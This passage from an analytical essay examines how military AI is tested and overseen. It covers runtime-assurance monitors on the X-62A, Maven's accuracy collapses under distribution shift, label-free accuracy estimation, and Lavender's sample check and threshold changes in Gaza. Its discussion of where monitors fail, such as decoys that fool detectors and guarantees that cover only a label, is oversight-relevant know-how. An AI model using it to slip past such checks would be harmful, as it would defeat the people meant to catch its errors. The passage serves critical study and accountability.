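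The aircraft also had protections that didn't depend on the agent. Under the rules, pilots would stop a fight if the jet dropped below 10,000 feet or came within 1,000 feet of another aircraft. The Air Current also describes an underlying system of "safety trips" from the late 1990s that monitors more than 200 limits. When the aircraft approaches one, the system disconnects the experimental controller, steadies the aircraft and gives control to a human safety pilot. The safety pilots could also switch the agent off, but they never had to in the dogfights. Kohler doesn't mention how often the automatic trips activated.

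The Test Pilot School did not change the safety trips when it installed the AI, which is probably the main reason the updates could be so fast. Testers didn't have to prove that each new agent was safe, because they trusted that no agent could get past a system they had relied on for more than twenty years.

### Who did the five jobs

| Job | AMMO | X-62A |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing what to test | Not public | Developers, test pilots and students at the school |
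| Measuring | Software for drift and versions; accuracy tests not public | Simulators, then pilots in flight |
| Judging the result | Not public | Numerical thresholds, then pilots' debriefs |
| Answering for the decision | No official named | No official named |
| Refusing | Sailors can reject a detection | A safety pilot can switch the agent off at any moment |

Both programmes sped up by automating much of the measurement, and both kept a person at the end of the process. The X-62A's safety pilot feels a bad manoeuvre at once and can stop it, whatever the cause, but a sailor gets no such signal when the drone's model misses a mine.

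The safety pilots also seem to have had more power over their programme than the sailors have over theirs. If the pilots had refused to fly with an agent, its testing would have ended that day. A sailor who distrusts a new mine detector can dismiss its alerts one by one, but nothing in the public accounts suggests that this would stop the Navy from sending that version to the rest of the fleet. Some missions already need ten fewer sailors, which also reduces the number of people whose agreement the Navy needs.

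### A monitor in place of the safety pilot

An expendable drone, like many of those in Ukraine, has nobody on board, and jamming may cut off the operator on the ground. Software could take over part of the safety pilot's job through runtime assurance, in which a monitor checks a system in use and hands control to a simpler, better-understood controller when the system nears a limit. The X-62A's safety trips are an abrupt version of this. *Safety Guardrails in the Sky* (Singletary, Cohen and colleagues, 2026) describes flights of a smoother version on the same aircraft.

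Their monitor needs a mathematical model of how the aircraft moves, a backup manoeuvre such as a level turn, and a safety function *h*, which is positive as long as the aircraft is within its limits. For a minimum altitude, *h* is simply the height above the floor. A positive *h* isn't enough by itself, because a diving aircraft may be above the floor with no room left to recover. The monitor therefore keeps predicting what would happen if the backup manoeuvre began now, and finds the smallest value of *h* along that path. Call this margin *m*. (The full version also checks that the manoeuvre ends in a safe condition.) The monitor then mixes the two sets of commands:

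command = (1 − λ) × pilot's command + λ × backup command, where λ = e^(−β*m*)

The constant β sets how early the monitor intervenes. Suppose β is 0.01 per foot and the aircraft is diving 2,000 feet above the floor. If recovery would take 1,700 feet, the margin is 300 feet and the backup gets 5 percent of the control. If a steeper dive would need 1,900 feet for recovery, the margin is 100 feet and the backup gets 37 percent. At a margin of zero, the backup has full control.

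In September 2024 the team tried this at 14 test points while a human pilot attempted to break the limits. The monitor kept the aircraft above its altitude floor and out of forbidden airspace. The g-forces briefly exceeded their limit by fractions of a g because the real aircraft's response was more complex than the simplified model's. Singletary and colleagues stress that the safety guarantee depends on that model. An earlier paper, *Collision Avoidance and Geofencing for Fixed-wing Aircraft with Control Barrier Functions* (2024), put a related monitor over a neural network flying a simulated X-62A.

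The monitor's main advantage for a force that retrains often is that it doesn't depend on how the agent works. Engineers can replace the agent every day without changing the monitor, provided the aircraft itself still behaves the same way.

### Monitors and misidentified targets

This works because the aircraft can measure its own altitude, speed and position, but it has no instrument that measures whether a vehicle is an ambulance. Suppose engineers wrote a safety function that was positive when the drone's target was a missile launcher and negative when it was an ambulance. The monitor would have to get the vehicle type from another source, most obviously from the detector. If the detector labeled an ambulance as a launcher, the function would be positive and the monitor would allow the attack, because its guarantee covers only the label.

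The safety trips on the X-62A kept two pilots and a rare aircraft from hitting the ground. A crash matters less for an expendable drone, which is supposed to destroy itself, and the people who need protecting are the ones near its target.

A monitor can still reduce that risk by using information that doesn't come from the detector. It can block attacks outside an approved area, which would protect a mapped hospital outside that area but not a bus driving through it. It can also compare the camera with a second sensor. If each wrongly accepts 2 percent of civilian vehicles and their errors are independent, both will accept about one civilian vehicle in 2,500. But errors are often not independent, and an enemy who puts heaters in inflatable launchers could add metal foil to fool a radar too.

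Another option is to hold fire when an image looks unlike the training data. This may help with an unfamiliar vehicle, but a good decoy is designed to look familiar. If the check relies on the detector's own embeddings, it also changes each time developers retrain the detector, so it needs its own regression tests. The X-62A had the advantage of safety trips that stayed the same. Someone must also decide how unfamiliar an image has to be before the drone holds fire, and a commander whose drones often return with unused munitions will want a looser threshold.

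The backup manoeuvre is also a problem. A fighter can return to level flight until its pilot takes over, but a small attack drone with a nearly empty battery has to come down somewhere. It could head for a point chosen before the flight, if it has the range and can still navigate. Choosing an empty field during the flight would again depend on a perception model.

Researchers are starting to bring sensors into the X-62A's tests. DefenseScoop reports that the aircraft used live infrared data in 27 autonomous intercepts across eight flights. Military & Aerospace Electronics' *Edwards AFB upgrades X-62 VISTA into open autonomy testbed* describes upgrades for testing agents with several types of sensor. An agent could follow the wrong heat source without exceeding any of the aircraft's 200 limits.

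None of these monitors would help with the covered trucks in the decoy case, because the drone already holds fire when its detector misses one. Only a test against known targets would reveal the loss in detection.

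## Target recognition that scored well in tests and worse in the field

A test against known targets can reveal that a detector misses covered trucks, but only if the test includes some. In a 2021 Air Force experiment, and repeatedly in Project Maven, the Pentagon's best-known programme for finding objects in drone and satellite images, models became much less accurate in conditions that nobody had prepared them for.

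### A missile seen from above

In December 2021 Major General Daniel Simpson, a senior Air Force intelligence officer, described a test of an experimental target-recognition program. According to Defense One's *This Air Force Targeting AI Thought It Had a 90% Success Rate*, the program did well when it had to find a single surface-to-surface missile in data from a sensor viewing at an angle. When it had to find several missiles in data from a different sensor, viewing from almost directly overhead, it was right about 25 percent of the time, though its confidence was 90 percent.

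The sensor and the number of missiles changed along with the angle, and Simpson didn't separate the effects of the three changes. He gave no sample size and no score for the first sensor, so outsiders can't work out how far the accuracy fell. Air Force Times later described the 25 percent as accuracy in real conditions, but Defense One's original report is about a test.

A model computes a confidence score along with each label. Training raises the score for right answers on the training images and lowers it for wrong ones, but the score need not drop on kinds of images the model has never processed. If the scores had been well calibrated, about nine in ten answers would have been right instead of one in four.

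Simpson blamed the people who chose the training data. More images from above would probably have helped, but the Air Force would first have needed to know that they were missing. Testing the model on a random tenth of the first sensor's images, held out from training, would have produced a good score without revealing the problem. Missy Cummings, a researcher and former Navy aviator, told Defense One that this brittleness appears when training data contain too much from one sensor or vantage point. An air force can't collect more images of Chinese or Russian missiles the way driverless-car companies can film more pedestrians.

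### What a held-out score covers

If developers hold out a random part of the data they have collected, the score estimates accuracy for the mix of conditions in that collection. For any mix,

overall accuracy = Σ (share of images in condition *c*) × (accuracy in condition *c*)

Suppose the vehicle detector from the decoy case gets 97 percent of images without snow right and 30 percent of images with snow. If one test image in ten shows snow, its score is 0.9 × 97 + 0.1 × 30 = 90.3 percent. In a northern winter, when eight images in ten show snow, its score falls to 0.2 × 97 + 0.8 × 30 = 43.4 percent, even though the detector is unchanged and every test label was correct. Researchers call such a difference between test data and field data a distribution shift.

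Testers can correct for the shift by looking up how often it snows where the drones will fly, but only if the test set includes some snow. Otherwise they have no accuracy figure for snow to use in the correction. Hiding the test images from the developer doesn't help, because a hidden set also covers only the conditions its collectors thought of.

An enemy who discovers that nets defeat a detector will put them on every vehicle, whereas snow doesn't become more common because a detector handles it badly. As the share of netted vehicles rises towards 100 percent, the detector's overall accuracy falls towards its accuracy on netted vehicles. Against such an opponent, the detector's lowest accuracy in any tested condition is a better guide than its average. Even that figure may be too high, because the enemy could choose an untested condition in which the detector does worse.

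### Maven outside the desert

The Pentagon started Maven in 2017 to find people and vehicles in drone video from the Middle East and Africa. Early accounts of its accuracy conflict. Trajectory Magazine's *Operationalizing Project Maven* repeats a press figure of about 80 percent a week after combat trials began. But *How the U.S. Military Learned to Embrace AI Warfare* (Kraus, 2026), a review of Bloomberg reporter Katrina Manson's book on Maven, recounts that special operators in Somalia found the first software useless and disconnected it. Even after it began to help, more than half of its detections were wrong. Both figures could be right if one came from labelled clips and the other from what crews saw on their screens.

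Manson told Hendrix (2026), in *Project Maven and the Age of AI Warfare*, about a problem in Somalia that an accuracy score could easily have hidden. The software assessed each video frame separately, so its marks flickered on and off and distracted the analysts. Even a detector that finds a truck in 80 percent of frames misses it in about six frames every second when the video runs at 30 frames a second.

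The later figures come mostly from Manson's reporting, including her interview with The Wire China and her book as summarised in another review, *Point, click, destroy* (2026).

| Conditions | Reported accuracy | Account |
|---|---|---|
| Afghanistan | 70% | *Point, click, destroy* |
| Philippines | 30% or lower | The Wire China |
| Ukraine, before retraining | 10 to 30% | The Wire China |
| Overall, published in 2024 | About 60%, against 84% for human analysts | Air Force Times |
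| Bad weather or poor visibility, published in 2024 | Below 30% | Air Force Times |

In the Philippines the background was green jungle instead of dusty ground. In Ukraine the models couldn't recognise objects in snow or tell intact tanks from those that had lost their turrets.

The rows don't form a trend, because the models, the objects and probably the definitions of accuracy varied. The comparison with human analysts, which comes from Pentagon data that Bloomberg published, also needs some care. Manson told The Wire China that the Maven team struggled to measure accuracy partly because it had no baseline for humans. The team also argued that the comparison was unfair, since software can search far more ground than any analyst and leave people to check what it finds. Software can also be quicker. *Point, click, destroy* recounts that an analyst took 40 seconds to notice a shepherd walking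 into the area of a planned strike, and that Maven detected him on the same video in less than a second.

Searching more ground also produces more false alarms. According to the same review, Maven still produced ten incorrect detections per square kilometre long after it arrived in Ukraine. At that rate, a search of 1,000 square kilometres would produce 10,000 incorrect detections, and an analyst who spent five seconds on each would need about 14 hours to check them.

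The Americans gathered satellite images of the Russian tanks lined up on the road to Kyiv and had the vendors retrain the models on them. Manson told The Wire China that detection scores "started to come back up", though it took time. Each round of retraining could be very fast. In Bateman and Manson (2026), *Inside the Pentagon's AI War Machine*, Manson describes staff phoning Microsoft and Amazon's cloud business and having algorithms retrained overnight.

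By May 2022, three months into the invasion, the Army's 18th Airborne Corps was frequently sending possible targets to the Ukrainians, and on its busiest day it sent 267, according to Kraus. How many of the 267 were what the software had labelled them can't be determined from that count. None of these accounts gives an accuracy figure for the retrained models or mentions whether anyone checked them on the desert footage they used to handle.

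### Speed figures for 2025 and 2026

No accuracy figure comparable to the 2024 ones seems to have become public since then, though officials have published a good deal about speed. The National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency (NGA) took over Maven's image recognition in 2023. In May 2025 its director, Frank Whitworth, said that the number of active users had more than quadrupled in about a year, to 20,000, and that latency, the delay before the model produces an answer, had improved by 80 percent (*VADM Whitworth Delivers Keynote at 2025 GEOINT Symposium*). Latency can improve while accuracy stays the same or gets worse.

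The Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS) collected the public evidence on Maven's main software in *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*. It cites exercises in which about 20 people matched the performance of an Iraq war targeting cell of more than 2,000. It also reports that more than 1,000 targets were struck on the first day of the war with Iran. These figures, too, measure output and staffing. NGA's *GEOINT Artificial Intelligence* describes Maven as distinguishing objects "with high accuracy".

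Manson reported in 2026 that, after a large effort to collect pictures of Chinese vessels, officials could show the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff an algorithm that recognised a Chinese destroyer, but accuracy at sea was still "not where anyone would want it to be". Some drone boats have only one camera, and a drop of spray on its lens can break the tracking. She told Bateman that automatic target recognition on American drones had not succeeded, partly because the algorithms arrived late and were hard to fit onto many different types of drone.

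The NGA checks models through its Accreditation of GEOINT AI Models scheme. Whitworth announced two accreditations in May 2025, nine months after starting the pilot. SpaceWatch.Global's *GEOINT 2026* (2026) reports a new accreditation campaign for computer vision that ran until 21 July 2026. According to Defense Daily's *NGA Launches Accreditation Pilot for AI Models*, the accreditors evaluate the "methodology and robustness" of a programme's development and test procedures.

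That approach could suit frequent retraining, because one sound procedure can produce many versions of a model. In the same speech, Whitworth described field equipment that lets soldiers create a new model in hours or days, far faster than anyone could accredit each one. But if a version inherits approval from the procedure that produced it, soldiers may use an accredited model in snow before anyone has tried it there. It is unclear how the agency treats such versions.

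### Estimating accuracy without labels

A detector in a new theatre produces thousands of images a day, but nobody has labelled them. Several automated methods estimate from the unlabelled images whether the detector still works.

Drift detection compares incoming images with the training images and raises an alert when they differ, as one of the tools for the Navy's mine-hunting drones does. It would probably have caught Maven's problem with snow in Ukraine, because snow changes almost every pixel of an image. It would probably have missed the problem with tanks that had lost their turrets, because a missing turret changes only a small patch of the image, even though it can determine whether a tank is still worth attacking.

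The tool can detect a small shift in every image from far fewer images than it needs to detect a large shift in a few. Suppose it tracks the average of a measurement with a standard deviation of 1. If snow shifts every image by half a unit, the tool needs about (2.80/0.5)² ≈ 30 images to detect the change, with the usual 5 percent false alarm rate and 80 percent power. If 6 images in 10,000 contain something new that shifts them by 5 units, the average moves by only 0.003, and the tool needs (2.80/0.003)² ≈ 870,000 images.

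A model's confidence gives a more direct estimate of its accuracy. The simplest method is to average its confidence on the new images. For Simpson's program, this would have given an estimate of 90 percent, which was 65 points too high.

A refinement uses held-out images to set a confidence cut-off. If the model gets 94 percent of those images right, and 94 percent of its answers score above 0.6, the cut-off is 0.6. Testers then use the share of answers on the new images that score above 0.6 as the estimated accuracy. This works when blur or darkness lowers confidence and accuracy together. It would have failed for Simpson's program. If the 90 percent was an average, at least three quarters of the program's scores must have been above 0.6, because no score can exceed 1. With the same cut-off, the estimated accuracy would have been at least 75 percent.

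Testers can also run two models on the same images and count how often they agree. Suppose both have accuracy *a*, choose between two labels and make their mistakes independently. They agree when both are right or both are wrong:

agreement = *a*² + (1 − *a*)²

If two detectors are equally accurate at a two-way classification and their errors are independent, 82 percent agreement implies that each is right 90 percent of the time. (It could also mean that each is right 10 percent of the time, though testers can usually rule that out.) The independence assumption is doubtful. Two detectors trained on the same desert footage will tend to fail on the same snowy scenes, and if both label every inflatable decoy as a launcher, they will be in full agreement on the decoys despite being wrong about all of them.

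A fourth method uses the trend reported in *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, that models that did better on old photographs also did better on new ones. An army could plot its older detectors' scores in snow against their scores on the standard test, then extend the line to estimate how a new version would do in snow. If detectors that score 90 percent on the standard test score 60 percent in snow, and those that score 92 percent score 63, a version that scores 94 percent should score about 66 in snow.

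The army needs labelled snow images to draw that line, although it can reuse the line for later versions. Retraining can also move a model off the line. Adding snow pictures to the training data may sharply raise accuracy in snow without changing the standard score, and adding only pictures of inflatables may lower accuracy on covered trucks, again with no change in the score. One variant needs no labels because it estimates the line from how often pairs of models agree, but mistakes the models share can make its estimate wrong too.

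No method that estimates a detector's accuracy from only the images and the models' outputs can work for every change in conditions. Two valleys could produce identical drone footage even if the warm, launcher-shaped objects are launchers in one and mostly inflatables in the other. The detector might be right 95 percent of the time in the first valley and 15 percent in the second. Its answers, its confidence and its agreement with other models would be the same in both, so the method would give both the same estimate, which would be at least 40 percentage points off in one of them. Testers can avoid this only by assuming something about how the conditions have changed, and an enemy who builds decoys is working to make that assumption false.

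A few real labels are much more useful for detecting a collapse in accuracy than a small drop. People can check a small random sample from the new conditions, much as Israeli officers did before approving the Lavender system. If Simpson's program had been right 90 percent of the time, the chance of it getting 10 or fewer out of 20 images right would have been less than one in 100,000. At 25 percent accuracy, it would have got about five right. Even if an analyst needs an hour per image, checking 20 takes less than three days. Detecting a one-point drop in accuracy still takes thousands of labels, and 20 images from the valley with the real launchers provide no information about accuracy in the other valley.

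### Combat as the test in Ukraine

Ukrainian drone makers get much of their evidence from combat. Ukraine built more than 1.5 million first-person-view drones in 2024, and the cheapest cost about $400 to assemble, according to *Army Leaders Embrace AI for Command Decisions as Pentagon Accelerates Technology Race* (2025). Some use computer vision to lock onto a target, so they can still hit it after jamming cuts the operator's control. Because the drones are so cheap, losing a few to find out whether an update works probably costs less than one formal flight test.

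The most specific public account of who decides how AI is used comes from Ihor Matviyuk, director of Aero Center, a Ukrainian company that builds semi-autonomous drones and deploys them at the front. Air Force Times reports that he has to keep deciding how much AI to use in the drones as the fighting and the software change. Operators command every strike at his company and at all the other Ukrainian drone companies that spoke to the reporter. So the company decides what the software may do, while operators judge each target. No independent tester appears in this account or in Manson's description of Maven's first months in Ukraine, when targeting staff sent requests for a better algorithm straight to the vendors.

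Live video immediately shows the operator what the software has locked onto, until jamming or the impact ends the transmission. Establishing the result of a strike, which armies call battle damage assessment, is harder. Maven couldn't do it in Ukraine as long as it failed to distinguish working tanks from those with their turrets blown off. Software with that fault can't confirm that a strike destroyed its target, and it may keep nominating wrecks.

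Matviyuk also estimated that automatic targeting catches fewer than half of the targets, because the rest are camouflaged. He considers it effective for large offensives in which the targets are in the open. Restricting a model to conditions where it has worked is a sensible response to distribution shift.

His estimate is possible only because people find the targets that the software misses. Matviyuk's company is working on using "the human element less and less" in the operator's job. If it succeeds, much of the evidence about missed targets will disappear unless someone keeps paying people to search the same footage.

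### Errors that combat doesn't record

Combat produces good records of some errors and very poor records of others.

| Event | What the unit's records are likely to contain |
|---|---|
| The software finds a real target and the drone hits it | Video and a claimed hit |
| The operator rejects a false alarm | A dismissed alert, if the software logs it |
| The software misses a vehicle | Nothing, unless a person or another sensor finds it |
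| The drone goes down before reaching a target | A lost drone, often with no clear cause |
| The drone hits a civilian whom the operator took for a soldier | A claimed hit |

The mistake in the last row is the most serious. The operator approved the strike because the person or vehicle looked like a target, and the video ends at impact, so finding the mistake usually takes a witness, a later flight or an investigation. These are rare on a contested front line.

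Suppose 5 percent of a drone's strikes hit the wrong object and the unit discovers one in ten of those mistakes, so its records show an error rate of 0.5 percent. An update then doubles the true rate to 10 percent, and the recorded rate rises to 1 percent. A force with complete records could detect the doubling after about 430 strikes with each version, but with these records it needs about 4,700, by the same calculation as for two separate test sets. By then the new version has hit the wrong object about 470 times, compared with about 235 for the old version over the same number of strikes.

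The undiscovered mistakes can also end up in the next training set. If developers retrain on footage of claimed hits, nine out of ten wrongful strikes are labeled as correct examples, and the new version becomes a little more likely to flag similar people and vehicles. The National Academies warn that taking in more operational data can significantly reduce a model's performance if those data are corrupted or poisoned, and in this case the data are corrupted without anyone tampering with them.

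Human review of each detection could catch some of these errors earlier. Maven's users can validate the labels its models produce, according to CSIS, and every correction could serve as a test label. But one officer quoted by Kraus described the work as a rapid "Accept. Accept. Accept." If reviewers accept 98 percent of detections after a glance, the precision calculated from the log will be 98 percent whether or not the labels are right.

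The United States has cut the staff who look for wrongful strikes. Early in 2026 defence secretary Pete Hegseth reduced the workforce of the Pentagon's Civilian Protection Center of Excellence by about 90 percent. He also cut the civilian casualty assessment team at Central Command, which runs operations in the Middle East, from ten people to one, according to a Politico report cited by Air Force Times. With fewer investigators, a force will record fewer wrongful strikes even if more occur, and an automated comparison based on those records would show an improvement.

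### The school in Minab

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the war with Iran, a Tomahawk missile hit an elementary school in Minab, in southern Iran. It killed at least 168 people, more than 100 of them under 12, according to United Nations and Iranian officials. Air Force Times reports that the school stood less than 100 yards from a Revolutionary Guard naval installation. The building had been inside the compound until a wall went up between 2013 and 2016.

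People briefed on preliminary findings told CNN that Central Command had created the coordinates from outdated Defense Intelligence Agency information, which didn't show the school. Former military officials told Semafor that humans, not AI, were to blame. Newsweek's *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (2026) describes press reports that also blame ignored warnings and over-reliance on AI. The Pentagon had not released its findings by 26 November 2026. The public evidence doesn't settle whether Maven helped select the school, or whether anyone checked the target before the launch.

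If the coordinates came from an old file, a more accurate detector would not have saved the school. An image model can correctly find a building at the listed position, and a retrained version can pass every regression test, while the file still lists the site as military. The information needed to correct the file was easy to find because the school had its own website.

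## Lavender: a system approved on a human check of a sample

In October 2023, about two weeks into the war in Gaza, the Israeli military reportedly approved a targeting model for wide use after intelligence staff checked a few hundred of its answers by hand. The model, Lavender, rates people instead of finding vehicles in images. +972 Magazine's *‘Lavender’* (2024), an investigation by Yuval Abraham with the sister site Local Call, describes the model based on interviews with six unnamed Israeli intelligence officers.

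By their account, developers trained Lavender on data about known members of Hamas and Palestinian Islamic Jihad, two armed groups in Gaza. It then used surveillance data to give almost every resident a score from 1 to 100 for how likely they were to be a militant. Staff checked a random sample of several hundred people it had marked and found that it had correctly identified a Hamas affiliation in 90 percent of cases. After that, officers could adopt its lists without examining the intelligence behind each name. At its peak, Lavender had marked 37,000 people, though this figure doesn't show how many were attacked.

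For suspected junior militants, the only remaining identity check was whether the target was a man. One senior officer said he spent 20 seconds on each target and reviewed dozens a day.

### The military's account

The Israel Defense Forces (IDF) reject these accounts. In a reply to the Guardian, which had also received them, the IDF denied using any AI system that identifies militants or tries to predict who is one, and called Lavender "simply a database" for cross-referencing intelligence. A longer statement by the IDF (2024), updated in October 2026, adds that a person's presence in the database can't be the sole basis for an attack. According to the statement, an analyst must identify each target, an authorized intelligence officer must approve it, and an operational commander decides whether to strike. Opinio Juris' *Expedient or Reckless?* (2024) observes that the military doesn't appear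 to deny using digital technology to produce targets on a large scale.

Some of the disagreement may come from comparing rules with practice, since a procedure can require an independent examination that officers skip. The disagreement about scores is harder to explain. Three people familiar with the system told the Washington Post that it estimates each person's likelihood of belonging to an armed group. In a 2023 lecture that +972 Magazine obtained, the head of an Israeli military AI centre also described ranking people by their similarity to known militants and choosing a threshold for attack.

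The Post's December 2024 investigation, which the NZ Herald republished, suggests that checking varied a great deal. Vetting a recommendation from Lavender or the Gospel, its sister system for buildings, took between three minutes and five hours. Before the war, two pieces of intelligence from human sources had to confirm a Lavender prediction. The military cut that to one at the start of the war, and some poorly trained soldiers attacked people with no confirmation. One person said that at times the only check was that the target was male.

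The Post's investigation makes it doubtful that 20 seconds was the norm everywhere, but it also supports the claim that some targets got almost no review. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Resnick Samotin, 2026) therefore seems to go too far when it cites the investigation in concluding that the early reports of decisions within seconds were probably wrong.

### What a sample of 300 can establish

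"Several hundred" is the only public figure for the sample. If it was 300 people and 270 were correct, the 95 percent interval is

0.9 ± 1.96 × √(0.9 × 0.1/300) = 0.9 ± 0.034

or roughly 87 to 93 percent. Applied to 37,000 people, a 10 percent error rate means about 3,700 wrongly marked, and anything from 2,400 to 5,000 would be consistent with the sample. A sample of 900 would have narrowed the interval to between 88 and 92 percent. For a single average, then, the sample was large enough, and tripling it wouldn't have changed the decision much.

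The staff had good reason to check by hand. Rainer Rehak, a computer scientist who has studied the system, says in *Civilian harm is pre-programmed into the system* (2026) that Lavender uses positive-unlabeled learning. In this method the training data contain some confirmed militants and a great many people whose status nobody has established. There are no confirmed civilians. Developers can hold out some of the known militants and count how many the model finds, which gives its recall, but they can't calculate its precision without knowing how many militants there are:

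precision = recall × number of militants / number of people flagged

Suppose the model finds 80 percent of militants and flags 37,000 people. Its precision is 86 percent if Gaza has 40,000 militants, but 65 percent if it has 30,000. Checking a sample by hand avoids having to guess the number of militants, but the result is only as accurate as the checkers' labels.

### Who counted as a militant

According to +972 Magazine, the checkers looked for "affiliation with Hamas". Hamas also governed Gaza, so it had police officers, clerks and rescue workers as well as fighters. The law, as the IDF itself states it, permits attacks on members of an organized armed group and on people who take a direct part in hostilities, a much narrower category than people affiliated with Hamas. If 30 of the 270 people counted as correctly marked had been civilian employees, fighters would have made up 240 of the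 300, or 80 percent, and the estimate of people wrongly marked would double to 7,400.

The training data may have contained the same confusion. A source who worked with the team that trained Lavender said the team used the term "Hamas operative" loosely and included civil defence workers. He thought this made the model more likely to pick out other civilians with similar patterns of communication. A checker who shared the team's loose definition would have marked those identifications as correct, so a second or third sample with the same checkers wouldn't have revealed the problem either.

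The reliability of the check also depends on the checkers' evidence. The senior officer said that most of Lavender's mistakes came from phones that a militant had given to a son, a brother or a stranger. A checker who relied on a phone's records could confirm that it belonged to a Hamas member and miss that someone else now carried it. Even a correct identification could go out of date within days, much as the file on the school in Minab did over several years.

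It is also not public whether the checkers knew that Lavender had flagged the people in the sample. A careful study would have mixed in people it hadn't flagged and hidden which were which. Otherwise, checkers may agree with the system by default. If 80 percent of the flagged people were militants and the checkers wrongly confirmed half of the others, the measured accuracy would still have been 90 percent.

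### A lower threshold after the check

Lavender lists people who score above a threshold, which an officer can lower without retraining the model. A senior officer told +972 Magazine that on days without enough targets, "we attacked at a lower threshold", and that he was under constant pressure to find more. He also said that the figure of 37,000 kept changing with the definition of an operative, and that broader definitions added police and civil defence workers.

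As with the vehicle detector, a lower threshold usually means lower precision. Suppose the staff took their sample when the list had 20,000 names, 90 percent of them correct. An officer then lowers the threshold and adds 17,000 names, of which only 60 percent are correct.

| | People marked | Correct | Wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original list | 20,000 | 18,000 | 2,000 |
| Added at the lower threshold | 17,000 | 10,200 | 6,800 |
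| Whole list | 37,000 | 28,200 | 8,800 |

Precision has fallen to 76 percent, and there are more than four times as many wrong names as before. The figure of 3,700 is therefore a rough guide at best, because it applies one day's error rate to a list that may have come from another day.

Changing the training labels has less predictable effects, because retraining can change everyone's score. The old sample then provides little evidence about the new list, even if both lists are the same length.

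The officers describe one sample check and do not mention another after the threshold or the definition changed. Repeating the check would have taken little work, since a sample of 100 added names was enough to reveal a fall from 90 to 60 percent. A program could have required such a sample before accepting any new threshold, although people would still have had to label the names.

### How reviewers respond to an AI's nomination

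Reviewing each name could in principle have caught many of the errors expected from the sample. Experiments on automation bias, the tendency to rely too heavily on automated advice, suggest that reviewers would have missed a good share of them even with more than 20 seconds per name.

In *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill*, Holbrook, Holman and colleagues (2024) had 135 people operate a simulated drone. In each trial, participants saw eight images for 0.65 seconds each, marked with enemy or civilian symbols. One image then reappeared without its symbol, and participants had to remember whether it had been marked enemy or civilian. A robot gave an opinion, which participants didn't know was random, and they could then change their answer before deciding whether to fire.

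When the robot disagreed, participants reversed their identification 58.3 percent of the time. Their accuracy in those trials fell from about 72 percent to 53.8 percent, little better than chance. Participants who reversed had initially been less confident than those who didn't. The researchers made the task hard on purpose and didn't design it to imitate real targeting, so the exact rate won't apply to an intelligence unit. As a rough illustration, a reviewer who noticed half of Lavender's 3,700 estimated errors, but deferred to the system as often as these participants deferred to the robot, would have stopped about 770 of them.

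Soldiers may be less likely than civilians to follow wrong advice from an AI. Kahn and colleagues gave 236 West Point cadets an aircraft-identification task from *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (2023), an earlier study of 9,000 adults in nine countries. Participants had seven or ten seconds to judge from the wings and tail whether an aircraft was friendly or hostile. They then received a recommendation, supposedly from an AI or a human analyst, and could change their answer. In the easier rounds with AI advice, cadets switched to a wrong answer in 3.9 percent of trials, compared with 9.0 percent for 702 civilians of similar age and education. In trials where the AI was wrong, the rates were 8.3 and 18.2 percent after adjusting for differences between the groups.

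Kahn and colleagues report that both groups also rejected correct advice in about 45 percent of trials. That figure probably overstates distrust. It covers 516 cadet trials, close to the number of all easier rounds with AI advice (236 × 5 × 4/9 ≈ 524), so it seems to include many in which the cadet was already right and had nothing to change.

The cadets changed their answers in 8.5 percent of trials when the researchers described the adviser as extensively tested, and in 4.6 percent when they described it as still in testing. Deferring more to a tested adviser is sensible if the testing was good, but an overly favorable test result can then weaken the review meant to catch the test's mistakes. Lavender's reviewers similarly reportedly cut their checks to a few seconds after finding that the system was usually right.

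In both experiments, people formed their own opinion before they received the advice, whereas Lavender's reviewers started from its nomination. *People Copy the Actions of Artificial Intelligence* gives some idea of how much starting from an AI's choice can matter. Participants had to pick out a terrorist from a group of people. Virtually nobody chose person C unaided, but 35 percent did after hearing that an AI had. In *Humans inherit artificial intelligence biases*, people who had worked with a biased AI kept making its errors even after the researchers took it away. Officers who have used a targeting model for months may therefore be poor judges of its next version, even if they label the new sample without its help.

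An army can test its reviewers as well as its model by adding known civilians to the queue and counting how many the reviewers reject. Reviewers who check only whether the target is male would reject the women and approve every man.

### The error rate people accepted

Automation could easily improve on the human review the officers describe. A script that blocked any change of threshold until someone had labelled a new sample would have caught more errors than a 20-second check of the target's sex. Ben Daniel (2026) argues in *Israel's leaders vowed to wipe out Gaza. AI made it possible* that once an army approves thousands of targets in seconds, a human signature on each strike reveals very little about who is being killed. So when a developer claims that automated validation is as good as human approval, the strength of the claim depends heavily on which human approval they mean.

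A shortage of time alone doesn't explain the short checks. The Post reported that about 300 soldiers worked in the target centre. If they had done nothing else, they could have spent an hour checking each of the 37,000 names in about ten 12-hour shifts. One intelligence source told +972 Magazine that junior militants weren't worth the time and that the army was willing to accept the errors. The senior officer also trusted the system because he thought a statistical method was more reliable than a soldier who had lost a friend two days earlier.

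People made those decisions about how much error to accept. Someone judged that 90 percent accuracy was good enough, and could have refused approval or asked for 99 percent. Kahn and colleagues distinguish automation bias in an individual from an organization's orders to trust a system more than its accuracy warrants. The officers' account of Lavender fits the second better, because they said the army essentially asked them to treat the system's output as an order.

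People also decided how many bystanders a strike could kill, and no accuracy test covers that decision. Two sources told +972 Magazine that in the first weeks the limit was 15 or 20 civilians for each junior militant. The IDF denies setting such limits by category and says it assesses each strike individually. In 20 strikes on homes with ten civilians in each, 90 percent accuracy would mean that two of the 20 targeted men were marked by mistake. Raising accuracy to 95 percent would spare one of those two men and the ten civilians in his home, but the other 190 civilians would be in the same danger.

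Having people in the chain didn't guarantee that anyone would refuse a strike. Abraham and Szor (2026) interviewed 24 Israeli soldiers for *‘NAZA’*, their film about the bombing, and conclude that the mass killing of civilians was intentional. One officer told them he had cleared strikes in hundreds of cases knowing that families were inside. The IDF says it attacks only military targets. If the officer's account is accurate, better information about the model's errors wouldn't have stopped him.

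The sample check also reduced the number of people who could refuse. Before the war, according to the Post, analysts needed at least two independent sources for an entry in the target bank, and a senior officer and a military lawyer had to validate it. Several people could therefore object to each new name. Once the army had accepted Lavender's lists as a whole, an analyst could hold up one strike by objecting to a name, but could stop the rest only by challenging a decision someone else had already made.

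## Two civilian precedents: medical device updates and the CrowdStrike failure

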